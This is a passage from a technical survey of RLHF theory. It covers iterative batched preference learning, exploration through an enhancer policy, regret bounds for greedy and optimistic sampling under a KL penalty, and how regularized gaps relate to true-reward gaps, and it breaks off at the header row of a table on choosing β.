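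The total variation penalty has no curvature away from u = 1. The policy can move probability from one response to another as soon as the estimated improvement exceeds β. Near that threshold, a small error can trigger the whole move, and the loss is proportional to the error instead of its square.

The χ² penalty protects against overrated rare responses, but it limits good ones just as much. If the response in the table really were better by 1, the best policy under the χ² penalty would still give it only 1.1% of the time, compared with 96% under the KL penalty. At the same β, the best policy under χ² is therefore much more cautious, and a policy that nearly maximizes the χ² objective may still miss much of the available true reward.

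## How does iterative RLHF in batches work, and what is proved about it?

Two-stage sampling updates the data-collecting policy only once, whereas companies usually update it many times. According to Xiong and colleagues, the teams behind Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA 2 typically deployed their latest model each week, had paid workers compare its responses, and trained again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites the same two model families as evidence that this iterative approach works in practice.

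Xiong and colleagues model iterative RLHF as T batches of m comparisons. In each round, the learner uses all the data so far to choose two policies. It samples m prompts, draws one response to each prompt from each policy, and asks a labeller to choose between the two responses. In the hybrid setting, these batches are added to an offline dataset. The LLaMA 2 team, for example, collected about 1.4 million new comparisons on top of its initial 1.5 million. Each round requires retraining a large model, so the number of rounds matters as well as the number of comparisons.

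### The main policy and the enhancer

In the algorithm, Online Iterative GSHF, the main policy π_t is the Gibbs policy for the current maximum-likelihood estimate θ_t, with no penalty or bonus for uncertainty. The algorithm uses a second policy, called the enhancer, only to make the comparisons informative. If a good offline dataset is available, the enhancer can be the reference model. Otherwise, it is chosen to generate responses whose reward, relative to the main policy's, is most uncertain.

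To measure this uncertainty, let φ(x,π) be the average features of π's responses to prompt x, and let

Σ_t = λI + Σ_{i<t} (average of z zᵀ over batch i),

where z is again the feature difference of a compared pair. The uncertainty of a policy π relative to the main policy is

U_t(π) = R_m · (average over the batch's prompts of ‖φ(x,π) − φ(x,π_t)‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}).

Here R_m is the earlier bound on the weight error with m in place of n, and with a slightly larger logarithm because it must hold in all T rounds. The enhancer maximizes U_t(π) among the policies that satisfy the KL limit

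β · E_x KL(π ‖ π_t) ≤ U_t(π).

In the earlier dataset, 99% of comparisons were about accuracy and 1% about length. Changing the average accuracy of responses by 0.1 contributes about 0.1 to the norm in U_t, while changing their average length by 0.1 contributes 1. The enhancer will therefore write responses of a different length from the main policy's. Offline GSHF would instead avoid changes in length, because it cannot collect the missing comparisons.

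The asymmetry helps because only the main policy has to be good. If both responses came from a main policy that always wrote long answers, comparing them would not show how length affects the reward. The enhancer can provide short answers for comparison, and the guarantee holds even if those answers are bad.

### Why the KL limit keeps the optimal policy

The three-term formula for the gap, applied to π_t and linear rewards, gives

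J(π*) − J(π_t) = ⟨θ_t − θ*, E_π_t φ − E_π* φ⟩ − β · E_x KL(π* ‖ π_t).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the inner product is at most U_t(π*), ignoring the small difference between the batch's prompts and the whole prompt distribution. The left side cannot be negative, because π* maximizes J. Therefore

β · E_x KL(π* ‖ π_t) ≤ U_t(π*),

which is exactly the KL limit. So π* is always among the policies the enhancer may choose, even though nobody knows which one it is. Since the enhancer has the largest uncertainty in this set, its uncertainty is at least U_t(π*), and hence at least the gap of the main policy. Either the two policies differ in a way the data do not yet cover, and comparing them is informative, or the main policy is already close to optimal.

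Suppose β = 0.1 and the main policy gives some response with probability 0.001. A policy that always gives this response has a KL penalty of 0.1 · log 1000, or 0.69. The limit lets the enhancer use that policy only if the reward difference is uncertain by at least 0.69. With less uncertainty, no plausible reward would justify moving so far from the main policy, so π* cannot be that far away either. As data accumulate, U_t shrinks and the enhancer must stay closer to the main policy.

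### How many rounds and comparisons

Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues needs no offline data and no assumption about coverage. For a target gap ε, set

m = d/(γ²ε²),

and let T be of order d log d (more precisely, large enough that T ≥ d log T). Then, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, one of the main policies has a regularized gap of order ε. The total number of comparisons is of order

mT = d²/(γ²ε²),

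up to logarithms. The theorem does not identify the successful round, so the algorithm picks the best main policy on a validation set.

The proof rests on a fact about matrices called the elliptical potential lemma. Let ψ_t be the length of the average feature difference between the main policy and the enhancer, measured with Σ_t⁻¹. The gap in round t is then at most about R_m · ψ_t. Adding the new batch to Σ_t multiplies the determinant of the matrix by at least 1 + ψ_t². But feature differences have length at most 1, so after T batches the determinant is at most (1 + T/(λd))^d times its starting value. Taking logarithms,

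Σ_t log(1 + ψ_t²) ≤ d · log(1 + T/(λd)).

A larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid of plausible weights. Each surprising batch shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a fixed fraction, so there can be only about d such batches, up to logarithmic factors. The eluder dimension extends this count to nonlinear rewards. Once T exceeds d by a logarithmic factor, ψ_t must be of order 1 in at least one round, though for very small ε the proof also needs T to grow with log(1/ε). In that round the gap is of order R_m, and m is chosen so that R_m is about ε.

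The table evaluates the formulas for ε = 0.1, without constants.

| Features d | Reward bound B | Batches T | Comparisons per batch m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 36 | 26,000 | 930,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 36 | 23 million | 810 million |
| 4,096 | 1 | 43,800 | 10.6 million | 460 billion |

With 4,096 features, weekly rounds would take more than 800 years. The omitted constants weaken the guarantee further. For d = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, setting every unspecified constant in the proof to 1 gives a gap bound of about 0.7 instead of 0.1. The theorem is informative about scaling but not useful for planning data collection.

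Batching requires almost no extra comparisons in this analysis. Xiong and colleagues also studied m = 1, where the learner updates after every comparison. The gaps of the main policy then add up to at most order d√T/γ over T rounds, so the average gap falls to ε after d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons. This is the same total as with larger batches, which need fewer model updates.

### Starting from an existing dataset

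Theorem 2 covers the hybrid version in which the enhancer stays at the reference model. Measuring features from those of π0 splits the inner product in the gap formula into two errors:

⟨θ* − θ_t, E_π* φ − E_π0 φ⟩ + ⟨θ_t − θ*, E_π_t φ − E_π0 φ⟩.

The error for π_t is easy to control, because the new comparisons are between π_t and π0, and the potential argument applies to them directly. The error for π* needs help from the offline dataset. Let S be the sum of z zᵀ over the offline comparisons, plus λI. The partial-coverage assumption is that

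(mT)^(1−α) · ‖E_π* φ − E_π0 φ‖_{S⁻¹} ≤ C_cov

for some α between 0 and 1. When the offline dataset is about as large as the online one, as it was for LLaMA 2, α is about 1/2. The assumption then says that the coverage factor of the shift from π0 to π*, measured with the normalized matrix Σ_D, is at most C_cov. Under this assumption the gap in some round is at most of order

√(d/(γ²m)) + C_cov · √(d/(γ²mT)),

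up to logarithms, and the total number of new comparisons is of order (d² + d·C_cov²)/(γ²ε²). (The printed theorem has d² under the first root, but the proof and the sample size both use d.)

By the earlier bound for the whole-policy penalty, Offline GSHF, which learns from the offline data alone, needs about d·C_cov²/(γ²ε²) comparisons under the same coverage. The hybrid total is never smaller, but the hybrid version is simpler because it needs no uncertainty estimate.

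Xiong and colleagues expect a further gain that their required sample size does not reflect. As the main policy approaches π*, comparing it with π0 becomes more like comparing π* with π0, which is the comparison needed to reduce the coverage term. In the accuracy and length example, suppose half of π*'s responses are long and almost none of π0's are. The shift in average length is 0.5, and the offline data give it a coverage factor of 0.5/√0.01 = 5. Suppose we then add an equal number of comparisons between π0 and a main policy close to π*. About half of these pairs differ in length, so the length entry of the pooled matrix rises from 0.01 to 0.255, and the coverage factor falls to about 1. The coverage part of the required sample size depends on the square of this factor, so it drops about 25-fold.

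In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose et al. (2024) criticized Theorem 2 for assuming coverage of π* and for not quantifying the advantage over purely offline or online learning. Their algorithm mixes a fixed number of offline pairs into every online update and places no condition on the quality of the offline dataset. For sequential problems with linear structure, they report that it needs fewer samples than the lower bounds for purely offline and purely online learning.

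### Why the rate stays slow

As in the slow offline bounds, the gap in both theorems is proportional to R_m, and the sample sizes ignore the KL term.

The main policy is an ordinary Gibbs policy, so the earlier bound w²/(8β) also applies to it, where w is the largest range of the reward error for any prompt. This bound would give the fast rate if the data determined every weight to within order 1/√n, because w² would then shrink as 1/n. But the potential argument shows only that, in some round, the difference between the average features of the main policy and the enhancer lies in directions the data already cover. Other directions, including ones the KL limit rules out, may remain poorly estimated. Later analyses do use the curvature of the objective, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* cites a bound on the total online loss that grows only logarithmically with the number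 of rounds.

### Large reward ranges

The factor 1/γ² again comes from the flat parts of the Bradley–Terry curve, and it grows as e^(2B). It is about 26 at B = 1, 23,000 at B = 5, and 485 million at B = 10. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes exponential dependence on the reward range as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids it through the choice of comparison policy. They see a problem with comparing the current policy with the reference model, as the hybrid version of GSHF does. Once the current policy wins nearly every comparison, the labels no longer help it improve.

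The SE-POPO algorithm runs in about as many intervals as the reward range R, with a fixed opponent policy in each. Within an interval, the learner aims for a high win rate against that opponent instead of a high reward. Suppose the best response has a reward 5 above the opponent's, so that it wins 99.3% of the time. A response whose win rate is within five percentage points of this has a reward at least 2.8 above the opponent's, so a rough estimate of the win rate is enough for a large improvement. The learner then makes its new policy the opponent. The best response is now ahead by at most 2.2, where the Bradley–Terry curve is more than 13 times as steep as at 5, and labels are more informative. Once no response beats the opponent by more than 1, a preference error translates into a reward error at most 20R times as large.

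The resulting sample size is of order d · R⁷ · log N/ε², where N is here the number of candidate rewards. R⁷ is larger than e^(2R) between R = 2 and R = 6, but about 50 times smaller at R = 10. Unlike Theorem 3, the theorem assumes that preference probabilities, rather than rewards, are linear in known features, and it bounds the true-reward gap against the best responses. It also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T as T, here the number of updates per interval, grows. The result shows that exponential dependence on R is avoidable, but it does not remove 1/γ² from the bounds on the regularized gap at a fixed β.

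### How each round improves the next

GSHF explores deliberately, but most practical systems just sample both responses from the latest model. Kim and colleagues explain why this can work so well. In the repeated DPO they study, each round uses only the newest batch and always measures the KL penalty from π0. As the current policy improves, its responses become more like those of π*, so the next batch provides more information about the differences that matter.

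Let r be the distance between the policy's weights (reward weights divided by β, as before) and those of π*. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of π* by any policy within distance r, measured by comparing feature covariances. Up to a common factor, a batch of n comparisons reduces the squared error to

r_new² ≈ C(r)/n.

In general, C(r) is at most e^(2r). The table uses this upper bound for C(r), an initial distance of 3, and batches of 1,000 comparisons, with the common factor set to 1.

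| Round | Coverage C(r) at the start | Squared error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.0011 |

If all 3,000 comparisons came from π0, the squared error would still be 0.13, and reducing it to 0.0011 would take about 360,000. The gain requires a minimum batch size. With 40 comparisons per batch, the first round would give a bound of about 10, worse than the initial squared distance of 9, so the improvement would never start. Kim and colleagues prove that once n exceeds a threshold of order C(r) at the initial distance, the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches the level set by n alone.

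Their common factor is far from 1 because it contains the exponential of twice the largest reward difference, much like 1/γ². The proofs set this factor aside by assuming bounded rewards, and they also assume that the responses of π* vary in every feature direction.

The recursion suggests how to divide a labelling budget. Early batches should be large because coverage is poor, later ones can be smaller, and the final batch should be large for precision. If C(r) grows somewhat faster than r², the number of rounds this schedule needs depends on the initial distance but not on the target accuracy.

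Kim and colleagues can reduce the number of rounds to two. Before training, they compute a sampling distribution designed to cover every feature direction, and they draw half of each round's data from it. They compare this with GSHF, which needs about d rounds and a new enhancer in each, although the accuracy targets differ, since theirs is an error in the policy's weights. For small errors, the earlier formula for the gap converts their sample size to order d/(βε), the fast rate. The sampling distribution has to be computed separately for every prompt, which is impractical for open-ended conversation.

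### Exploring without measuring uncertainty

Poor coverage by the reference model can still slow learning at first, even when responses are sampled from the latest model. Xie and colleagues constructed problems with two responses in which the reference model rarely gives the better one. On these problems, when β is below 0.087, online DPO with one comparison per round can keep a regularized gap of at least 1/8 for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. Kim and colleagues' threshold is also exponentially large when π0 hardly ever produces the responses that π* favours.

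An enhancer would seek out the rare response, but the uncertainty estimate it needs has no known formula for neural networks. Practitioners therefore use other ways to make the two policies differ. Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic paired models saved at different points in training, and that Meta varied the sampling temperature. The enhancer can also return the response that the reward model ranks highest among k responses from the main policy. Its KL divergence from the main policy is then at most log k − (k − 1)/k, which is about 1.2 for k = 8. All of these methods keep the enhancer fairly close to the main policy, but none targets the directions that the data fail to cover.

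Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, replaces the uncertainty estimate with one extra term in the DPO loss. In each round, the learner compares a response from the current policy with a response ã from the reference model. It then minimizes

DPO loss + c · Σ_i log π(ã_i|x_i),

where c > 0 sets the strength of exploration. The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already gives, which pushes the policy towards others. It is also a form of optimism. Rearranging the Gibbs formula gives β log Z(x) = r(x,ã) − β log(π(ã|x)/π0(ã|x)), so a lower π(ã|x) corresponds to a reward estimate under which the best attainable objective, β log Z(x), is higher. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes a close relative, value-incentivized preference optimization, which adds this attainable value to the reward-fitting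 step and has guarantees for linear rewards.

The number of samples XPO needs grows as 1/ε² and depends on how well the best possible data-collecting policy could cover the policy class, rather than on how well π0 covers it. In the example with two responses, this coverage is at most 2, so the factor e^(1/(8β)) disappears, but a factor exponential in the reward range remains. The extra term also makes the training problem non-convex, even for linear rewards, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to solve as β shrinks.

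Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, return to an explicit estimate of uncertainty. They average a frozen model's last-layer activations over each response, project them to a lower dimension, and use the results as features. Their bonus is proportional to √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z), where V is λI plus the sum of z zᵀ over past comparisons. This is the elliptical measure that GSHF uses, in a form that can be computed for a language model. The theoretical size of the bonus again contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward bound, so in practice they rescale the bonus by its median over past comparisons. Their analysis also introduces a diversity condition, which requires the comparisons in every round to vary in all feature directions. When this condition holds with a sizeable constant, ordinary sampling already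 covers the feature space, so the bonus is less necessary.

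## When can the KL penalty replace pessimism and exploration bonuses?

Pessimism and the enhancer both need a measure of uncertainty that is hard to compute for a neural network. Greedy sampling doesn't need one. The learner fits a reward, samples responses from the resulting Gibbs policy, and repeats. In a bandit problem without a KL penalty, this can fail permanently because the learner may settle on a mediocre response and never try the best one. With the penalty, the Gibbs policy keeps giving some probability to every response that the reference model can produce. Recent theorems show that this randomness can make pessimism and exploration bonuses unnecessary, but the bounds then include a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

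### Logarithmic regret with an exploration bonus

Theorists usually score an online learner by its cumulative regret, the sum of its regularized gaps over T rounds with one prompt each:

Reg(T) = Σ_{t≤T} [J(π*) − J(π_t)].

Without a KL penalty, any learner's worst-case regret grows at least as √T, so its average gap shrinks no faster than 1/√T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that with the penalty, a learner can keep regret logarithmic in T without any assumption about coverage. In its setting, the learner receives noisy numerical ratings, and the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a class of N candidates.

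Their algorithm, KL-UCB, is optimistic. It fits a reward r̂ by least squares, adds a bonus b, and samples from the Gibbs policy for r̂ + b. The bonus is

b(x,a) = min{1, √(16 · log(NT/δ)) · U(x,a)},

where U(x,a) is the largest value of

|r(x,a) − r′(x,a)| / √(λ + Σ_i (r(x_i,a_i) − r′(x_i,a_i))²)

over pairs of candidate rewards r and r′. It is large when two candidates agree on the past data but disagree about the new response. With high probability the fitted reward is within b of the true one everywhere, so the raised estimate is never too low.

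Optimism makes it possible to replace the unknown policy p_s in the variance formula with the learned policy. In the proof for KL-PCB, the errors were never positive, so the mean squared error was largest at π*. Here Δ is never negative, and the same argument makes the mean squared error largest at π_t. Since Δ is at most 2b,

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (1/β) · E_{π_t} Δ² ≤ (4/β) · E_{π_t} b².

The learner draws its next response from π_t, so a large gap requires large bonuses on the responses it is about to try. Summing over rounds gives a regret of order

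(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where d_E is the eluder dimension. The older argument drops the KL term and bounds each gap by 2E_{π_t} b, without the square. To see how much this matters, take a single feature direction whose bonus after k observations is proportional to 1/√k. Over a million rounds, the values of 1/√k add up to about 2,000, while the values of 1/k add up to about 14.

For linear rewards, U(x,a) is at most √(φᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ), which is the elliptical measure from GSHF, computed from the features of single responses instead of feature differences. The bonus is then essentially the per-response penalty of Offline GSHF with the opposite sign. Both d_E and log N are of order d log T, so the regret is of order d²(log T)²/β. The online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues has a regret bound of order d√T/γ when it updates after every comparison.

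Wang and colleagues also proved that KL-UCB has regret of at most order √(T · d_E · log(NT/δ)) for any β. This bound can be smaller than the logarithmic one when β is small, because the logarithmic bound contains 1/β. The two are equal when the average gap they guarantee is β, which is also where the sample-size results cross over.

The earlier lower bound on sample size shows that the factor 1/β is unavoidable. J is concave in the policy, so the average of a learner's T policies has a gap of at most Reg(T)/T, and a very small regret would contradict the lower bound. The worst-case regret is therefore at least of order (log N)/β once the average gap is below β. This argument does not settle whether the factors d_E and log T are needed. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji et al., 2026) covers the special case without prompts or shared features.

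Zhao and colleagues also study problems with H successive decisions. They replace the optimal policy with the learned policy one step at a time, so that each replacement is a bandit problem. This gives another logarithmic bound, with an extra factor of H².

### Why greedy sampling keeps exploring

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Wu and colleagues, removes the exploration bonus. In each round, the learner samples a prompt, draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference model, and asks for a comparison of the two. It then refits the reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the Gibbs policy for the new estimate. This is close to the hybrid algorithm of Xiong and colleagues with the reference model as the enhancer, but needs no offline dataset.

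The analysis rests on the limits, mentioned earlier, to how far Gibbs policies can differ. With rewards between 0 and 1, both e^(r/β) and its average Z(x) lie between 1 and e^(1/β), so for every response

e^(−1/β) ≤ π_r(a|x)/π0(a|x) ≤ e^(1/β)

The probabilities that two such policies assign to any response therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). Without the penalty, this factor is unbounded, since one policy could give probability 1 to a response that the other gives probability 0.

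In the earlier example about the South African president, the reference model gives the Ramaphosa answer 40% of the time. If rewards now lie between 0 and 1, the worst possible estimate assigns 1 to the Zuma answer and 0 to the Ramaphosa answer. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy for this estimate still gives the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time, so its samples continue to provide evidence against the estimate. At β = 0.1, it gives that answer about once in 33,000 prompts.

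### The proof without the eluder dimension

Wu and colleagues proved that the regret of greedy sampling is logarithmic in T, but their bound, of order (1/β) · e^(2/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ), still contains the eluder dimension d_E. (The theorem in the main text has e^(1/β) instead of (1/β) · e^(2/β), but the proof in the appendix gives the larger expression.) In September 2026, Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension with a shorter argument. Let Δ_t be the reward error in round t. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, their proof has four steps.

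1. **Bound the gap by a squared error.** Subtracting the reference model's average error for each prompt leaves the policy unchanged. The variance formula then bounds the gap in round t by S_t/β, where S_t is the mean of (Δ_t(x,a) − Δ_t(x,a′))² with a drawn from the intermediate policy p_s and a′ from π0.
2. **Control the error on past data.** For any past policy π_i, consider the same mean with a drawn from π_i instead. A property of maximum likelihood ensures that these means, added over all rounds i < t, total at most 24e² · log(2NT³/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every t at once.
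3. **Change the policy.** Since p_s and π_i are both Gibbs policies, S_t is at most e^(2/β) times the mean for π_i. This is true for every past round, so it is true for their average, and S_t ≤ 24 · e^(2+2/β) · log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).
4. **Add up the rounds.** The sum of 1/(t − 1) from t = 2 to T is at most 1 + log T.

The regret is therefore of order

(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

Step 3 makes the eluder dimension unnecessary because every past policy has sampled, at some minimum rate, whatever p_s would choose. For linear rewards, log N is of order d log T, so the regret grows in proportion to d instead of d².

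### The size of the exponential factor

| β | e^(1/β) | e^(2/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ |

At β = 1 the factor is harmless. At β = 0.1, the factors (1/β) · e^(2/β) alone imply about 490 billion comparisons for an average gap of 0.01, before any other constant. The usual values of β are no larger than 0.1, so the theorem gives standard implementations no useful guarantee if rewards span a range of 1. (For a range of R, the exponent becomes 2R/β, so β matters only relative to the spread of the rewards.)

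With comparisons, a small change to step 3 halves the exponent in the regret bound from 2/β to 1/β. The second response always comes from π0, so whichever policy supplies the first, the mean squared error on the pair is at least the variance of Δ_t under π0. The intermediate policy p_s differs from π0 by a factor of at most e^(1/β), so the variance of Δ_t under p_s is at most e^(1/β) times as large. The regret is then of order (1/β) · e^(1/β) · log T · log(NT/δ), which is 22,000 times smaller than before at β = 0.1.

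This version of the proof never uses the first response in each pair, so it would work equally well if both responses came from the reference model in every round. The learner does sample from its improving policy, but those samples do not tighten the eluder-free bound. The argument shows that sampling from the reference model alone provides enough exploration when β is large.

Wu and colleagues left open whether an exponential factor is fundamental to greedy sampling. The following example suggests that some such factor is. Let β = 0.1, and suppose the reference model π0 gives one response with probability e^(−10), or about once in 22,000 attempts. This response has reward 0 or 1, and all others have reward 0. If its reward is 1, π* gives it half the time. Suppose its reward is 1 but the learner's initial estimate is 0. The learner's policy is then π0, and the rare response appears in a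 comparison only about once in 11,000 rounds. Until then, the votes contain no information about its reward, so the learner may keep the wrong estimate. If it does, it loses 0.069 per round, or about 760 in total before the first informative vote. In general, the total loss is about 0.35 · β · e^(1/β). An optimistic learner would assign the untested response a high reward and try it almost immediately.

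### Greedy policies from a fixed dataset

The offline version fits the reward once, without pessimism, and outputs its Gibbs policy. For Bradley–Terry data, Wu and colleagues guarantee a gap of at most ε with

n ≥ (6/β) · e^(1+2/β) · C · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. Here C is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair of responses under π0 and its frequency in the data. If both responses in every comparison come from π0, the authors' proof treats C as 1. The exponent can again be 1/β instead of 2/β, since only one of the two responses in the proof requires a change of policy.

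This result gives the fast rate without a penalty for uncertainty, but it does not make pessimism redundant. Wu and colleagues' single-policy coverage condition concerns the reference model, while KL-PCB, the pessimistic algorithm, needs coverage of π*. The greedy guarantee extends coverage from the reference model to π* through the exponential factor, which is the worst coverage that any Gibbs policy could have. The pessimistic bound depends on D²(π*), which may be far smaller when π* mostly gives common responses.

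If π* relies on a rare response, pessimism cannot help either. In the example above, a dataset of a few thousand comparisons from π0 will probably not contain the rare response. Any policy chosen without evidence about it has a gap of at least 0.044 in one of the two cases, and the best compromise gives the response about 7% of the time. Pessimism helps when π* does not rely on the rare response but a few misleading votes make it look good.

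### Greedy and optimistic bounds as β falls

Greedy sampling has the smaller regret bound, by the comparison of Wang and colleagues, when e^(2/β) · log T is below the eluder dimension. For linear rewards this means roughly e^(2/β) < d, or β > 2/log d. With 4,096 features the threshold is about 0.24. At β = 0.1, the number of features would have to exceed 485 million. (With the exponent 1/β, the threshold for 4,096 features is 0.12.)

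The next table gives both bounds as average gaps per round, for d = 100 and 100 million rounds. Both d_E and log N are set to d log T, and all constants are omitted.

| β | Greedy bound | Optimistic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 million | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | more than 10⁸⁰ | 0.18 |

As β falls below 0.18, the optimistic bound stops rising because the √T bound is then smaller. The greedy bound has no such cap, and at β = 0.25 it already exceeds 2, the largest possible gap. This is consistent with the limit as β approaches zero, where the problem becomes an ordinary bandit problem and optimism still works but greedy sampling may not.

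A learner that receives comparisons can explore without making its policy optimistic. BT-UCB, a variant by Wang and colleagues, draws the first response from the greedy policy and then picks the response whose reward is most uncertain relative to the first. The proof starts from the earlier bound w²/(8β), where w is the range of the reward error. Some response must have a reward error that differs from the first response's by at least w/2, so the comparison tests the reward where it could be most wrong. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is the smaller of d_E/β and √(d_E · T), with no exponential factor.

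BT-UCB serves the same purpose as the enhancer but chooses a separate response for each prompt. To do this, it has to search all possible responses for the most uncertain one, which is not feasible for a language model without approximation. As with the enhancer, a poor second response does not increase the bound, even though a user of a deployed system might have to read it.

Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off in a small simulation with numerical ratings, three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards. They ran greedy sampling and KL-UCB for 5,000 rounds at ten values of 1/β from 0.5 to 2,000, averaging over 10 random seeds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when 1/β was small or moderate, but KL-UCB had lower regret when 1/β was large. The simulation supports the predicted direction of the change, but five candidate rewards are too few to show whether greedy sampling's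 regret avoids dependence on the eluder dimension in a rich reward class.

An earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues had a slightly different result. It used comparisons, linear rewards, five-dimensional prompts and six fixed responses, with β = 1 and five repetitions. The regret of greedy sampling grew at nearly the same rate as that of an optimistic method but ended slightly higher. The size of the bonus may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues multiplied their measure of uncertainty by 0.3 or 0.5, whereas the theory would require a coefficient above 13 in the simulation of Wang and colleagues. A coefficient that large can keep the bonus at its cap of 1 until the learner has rated a response about 170 times. Such a bonus may add more regret than it removes when the Gibbs policy already explores.

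### Preferences without a reward

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no reward produces them. The general preference model replaces the reward with P*(x,a,a′), the probability that people prefer answer a to a′ given prompt x.

Without a reward, theorists define the best policy through a game between two policies. The value of the game to the first is

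J(π, π′) = E_x [ P*(x,π,π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π0) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π0) ],

where P*(x,π,π′) is the first policy's average win rate. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, and its value is 1/2. The gap of a learned policy is 1/2 minus its value against the opponent that exploits it best.

The equilibrium policy has the Gibbs form, with each response's win rate against that policy in place of the reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio bounds still apply. Wu and colleagues used these bounds to prove the first logarithmic regret bound for this model and the first offline sample size of order 1/ε. Earlier work with optimism and pessimism needed order 1/ε² samples.

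The hidden constants in their online bound are very large, since they include a term of order e^(9/β)/β³. Wang and colleagues reduced them with a more direct proof. Let π̂ be the learned policy and π̃ its best opponent. The gap, G, satisfies an exact identity much like the one for rewards:

G = β · E_x KL(π̂ ‖ π̃).

G is also at most the sum over responses of (π̂ − π̃) times the error in the estimated win rate. If the two policies are close, this sum is small. If they are far apart, the identity makes G large. Quantifying both statements with the curvature of the KL divergence and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

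G ≤ (2/β) · e^(1/β) · E[(P̂ − P*)²],

where P̂ is the estimated preference model, and the average is over pairs with one response from π̂ and the other from π0. The algorithm compares exactly such pairs, so an analysis based on the eluder dimension needs no further change of policy, and its regret bound is of order (1/β) · e^(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ). Removing the eluder dimension requires the comparison with past policies again. That multiplies the exponential by e^(2/β), for a total of e^(3/β), and replaces d_E with log T.

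The same argument works for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL. Such a penalty makes the gap grow with the squared distance between π̂ and π̃, and the gap is again at most a constant times the squared error. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee et al., 2026) covers this wider family of penalties. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper proves polylogarithmic regret for greedy sampling, assuming a particular form for the preferences and good coverage of the features.

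## What does a small regularized gap say about the true reward?

All the fast rates so far concern the regularized gap, which includes the KL penalty. Users of a model receive its responses, and the penalty makes no difference to them. Let V(π) = E_π r* be the expected true reward, so that J(π) = V(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π0), with the divergence averaged over prompts. For any comparison policy π, rearranging the definition gives

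V(π) − V(π̂) = J(π) − J(π̂) + β · KL(π ‖ π0) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π0).

No policy has a higher J than π*, so

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − J(π̂)] + β · KL(π ‖ π0) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π0).

The true-reward gap is therefore at most the regularized gap plus β times the difference in KL divergence from the reference model. More data shrinks the regularized gap but does not change the term β · KL(π ‖ π0).

### When the conversion says little

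Suppose the comparison policy always gives the same 36-token response, and π0 gives each of those tokens a probability of one half. The policy's KL divergence from π0 is then 36 ln 2, or about 25 nats, so at β = 0.1 the middle term is about 2.5. If rewards and their estimates lie between 0 and 1, the last term can subtract at most 1, by the earlier limit on a Gibbs policy's KL penalty. The bound is therefore at least about 1.5 even when the regularized gap is zero, which is uninformative because the true-reward gap cannot exceed 1.

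A tighter derivation would not help. If that response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, π* raises the response's probability by a factor of at most e^10, from about 10^−11 to 3 × 10^−7. A learner that finds π* exactly therefore has no regularized gap but misses nearly all the available reward.

Comparing π̂ with π* removes this problem, but the slow rate remains. In the example of the South African president, with β = 1, underrating the better answer by 1 gave a regularized gap of 0.10 and a true-reward gap of 0.37. Underrating it by 0.1 gives gaps of 0.0007 and 0.029. Making the error ten times smaller shrinks the regularized gap about 140-fold but the true-reward gap only 13-fold, because J is flat at its maximum π* and V is not.

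*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* handles this comparison through the total variation distance between the two policies. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2), then gives, for rewards between 0 and 1,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ √((J(π*) − J(π̂))/(2β)).

At β = 0.1, a regularized gap of 0.001 guarantees only that the policy's true reward is within 0.07 of π*'s. A regularized gap of order 1/(βn) guarantees only a true-reward gap of order 1/(β√n).

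### Choosing β

Since the unwanted term is proportional to β, one can try to reduce it by lowering β as data accumulate. Suppose the regularized gap is at most C·d/(βn) for some constant C, and the comparison policy has divergence K from π0. The true-reward gap is then at most

C·d/(βn) + βK.

The first term falls as β grows and the second rises. They are equal at β = √(C·d/(K·n)), which minimizes the sum and gives

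2√(C·d·K/n).

This is the slow rate: a true-reward gap of ε takes 4C·d·K/ε² comparisons. The table uses C·d = 100 and K = 4.

| Comparisons n | Regularized gap at β = 0.05 | True-reward bound at β = 0.05 | Best β | True-reward bound at best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
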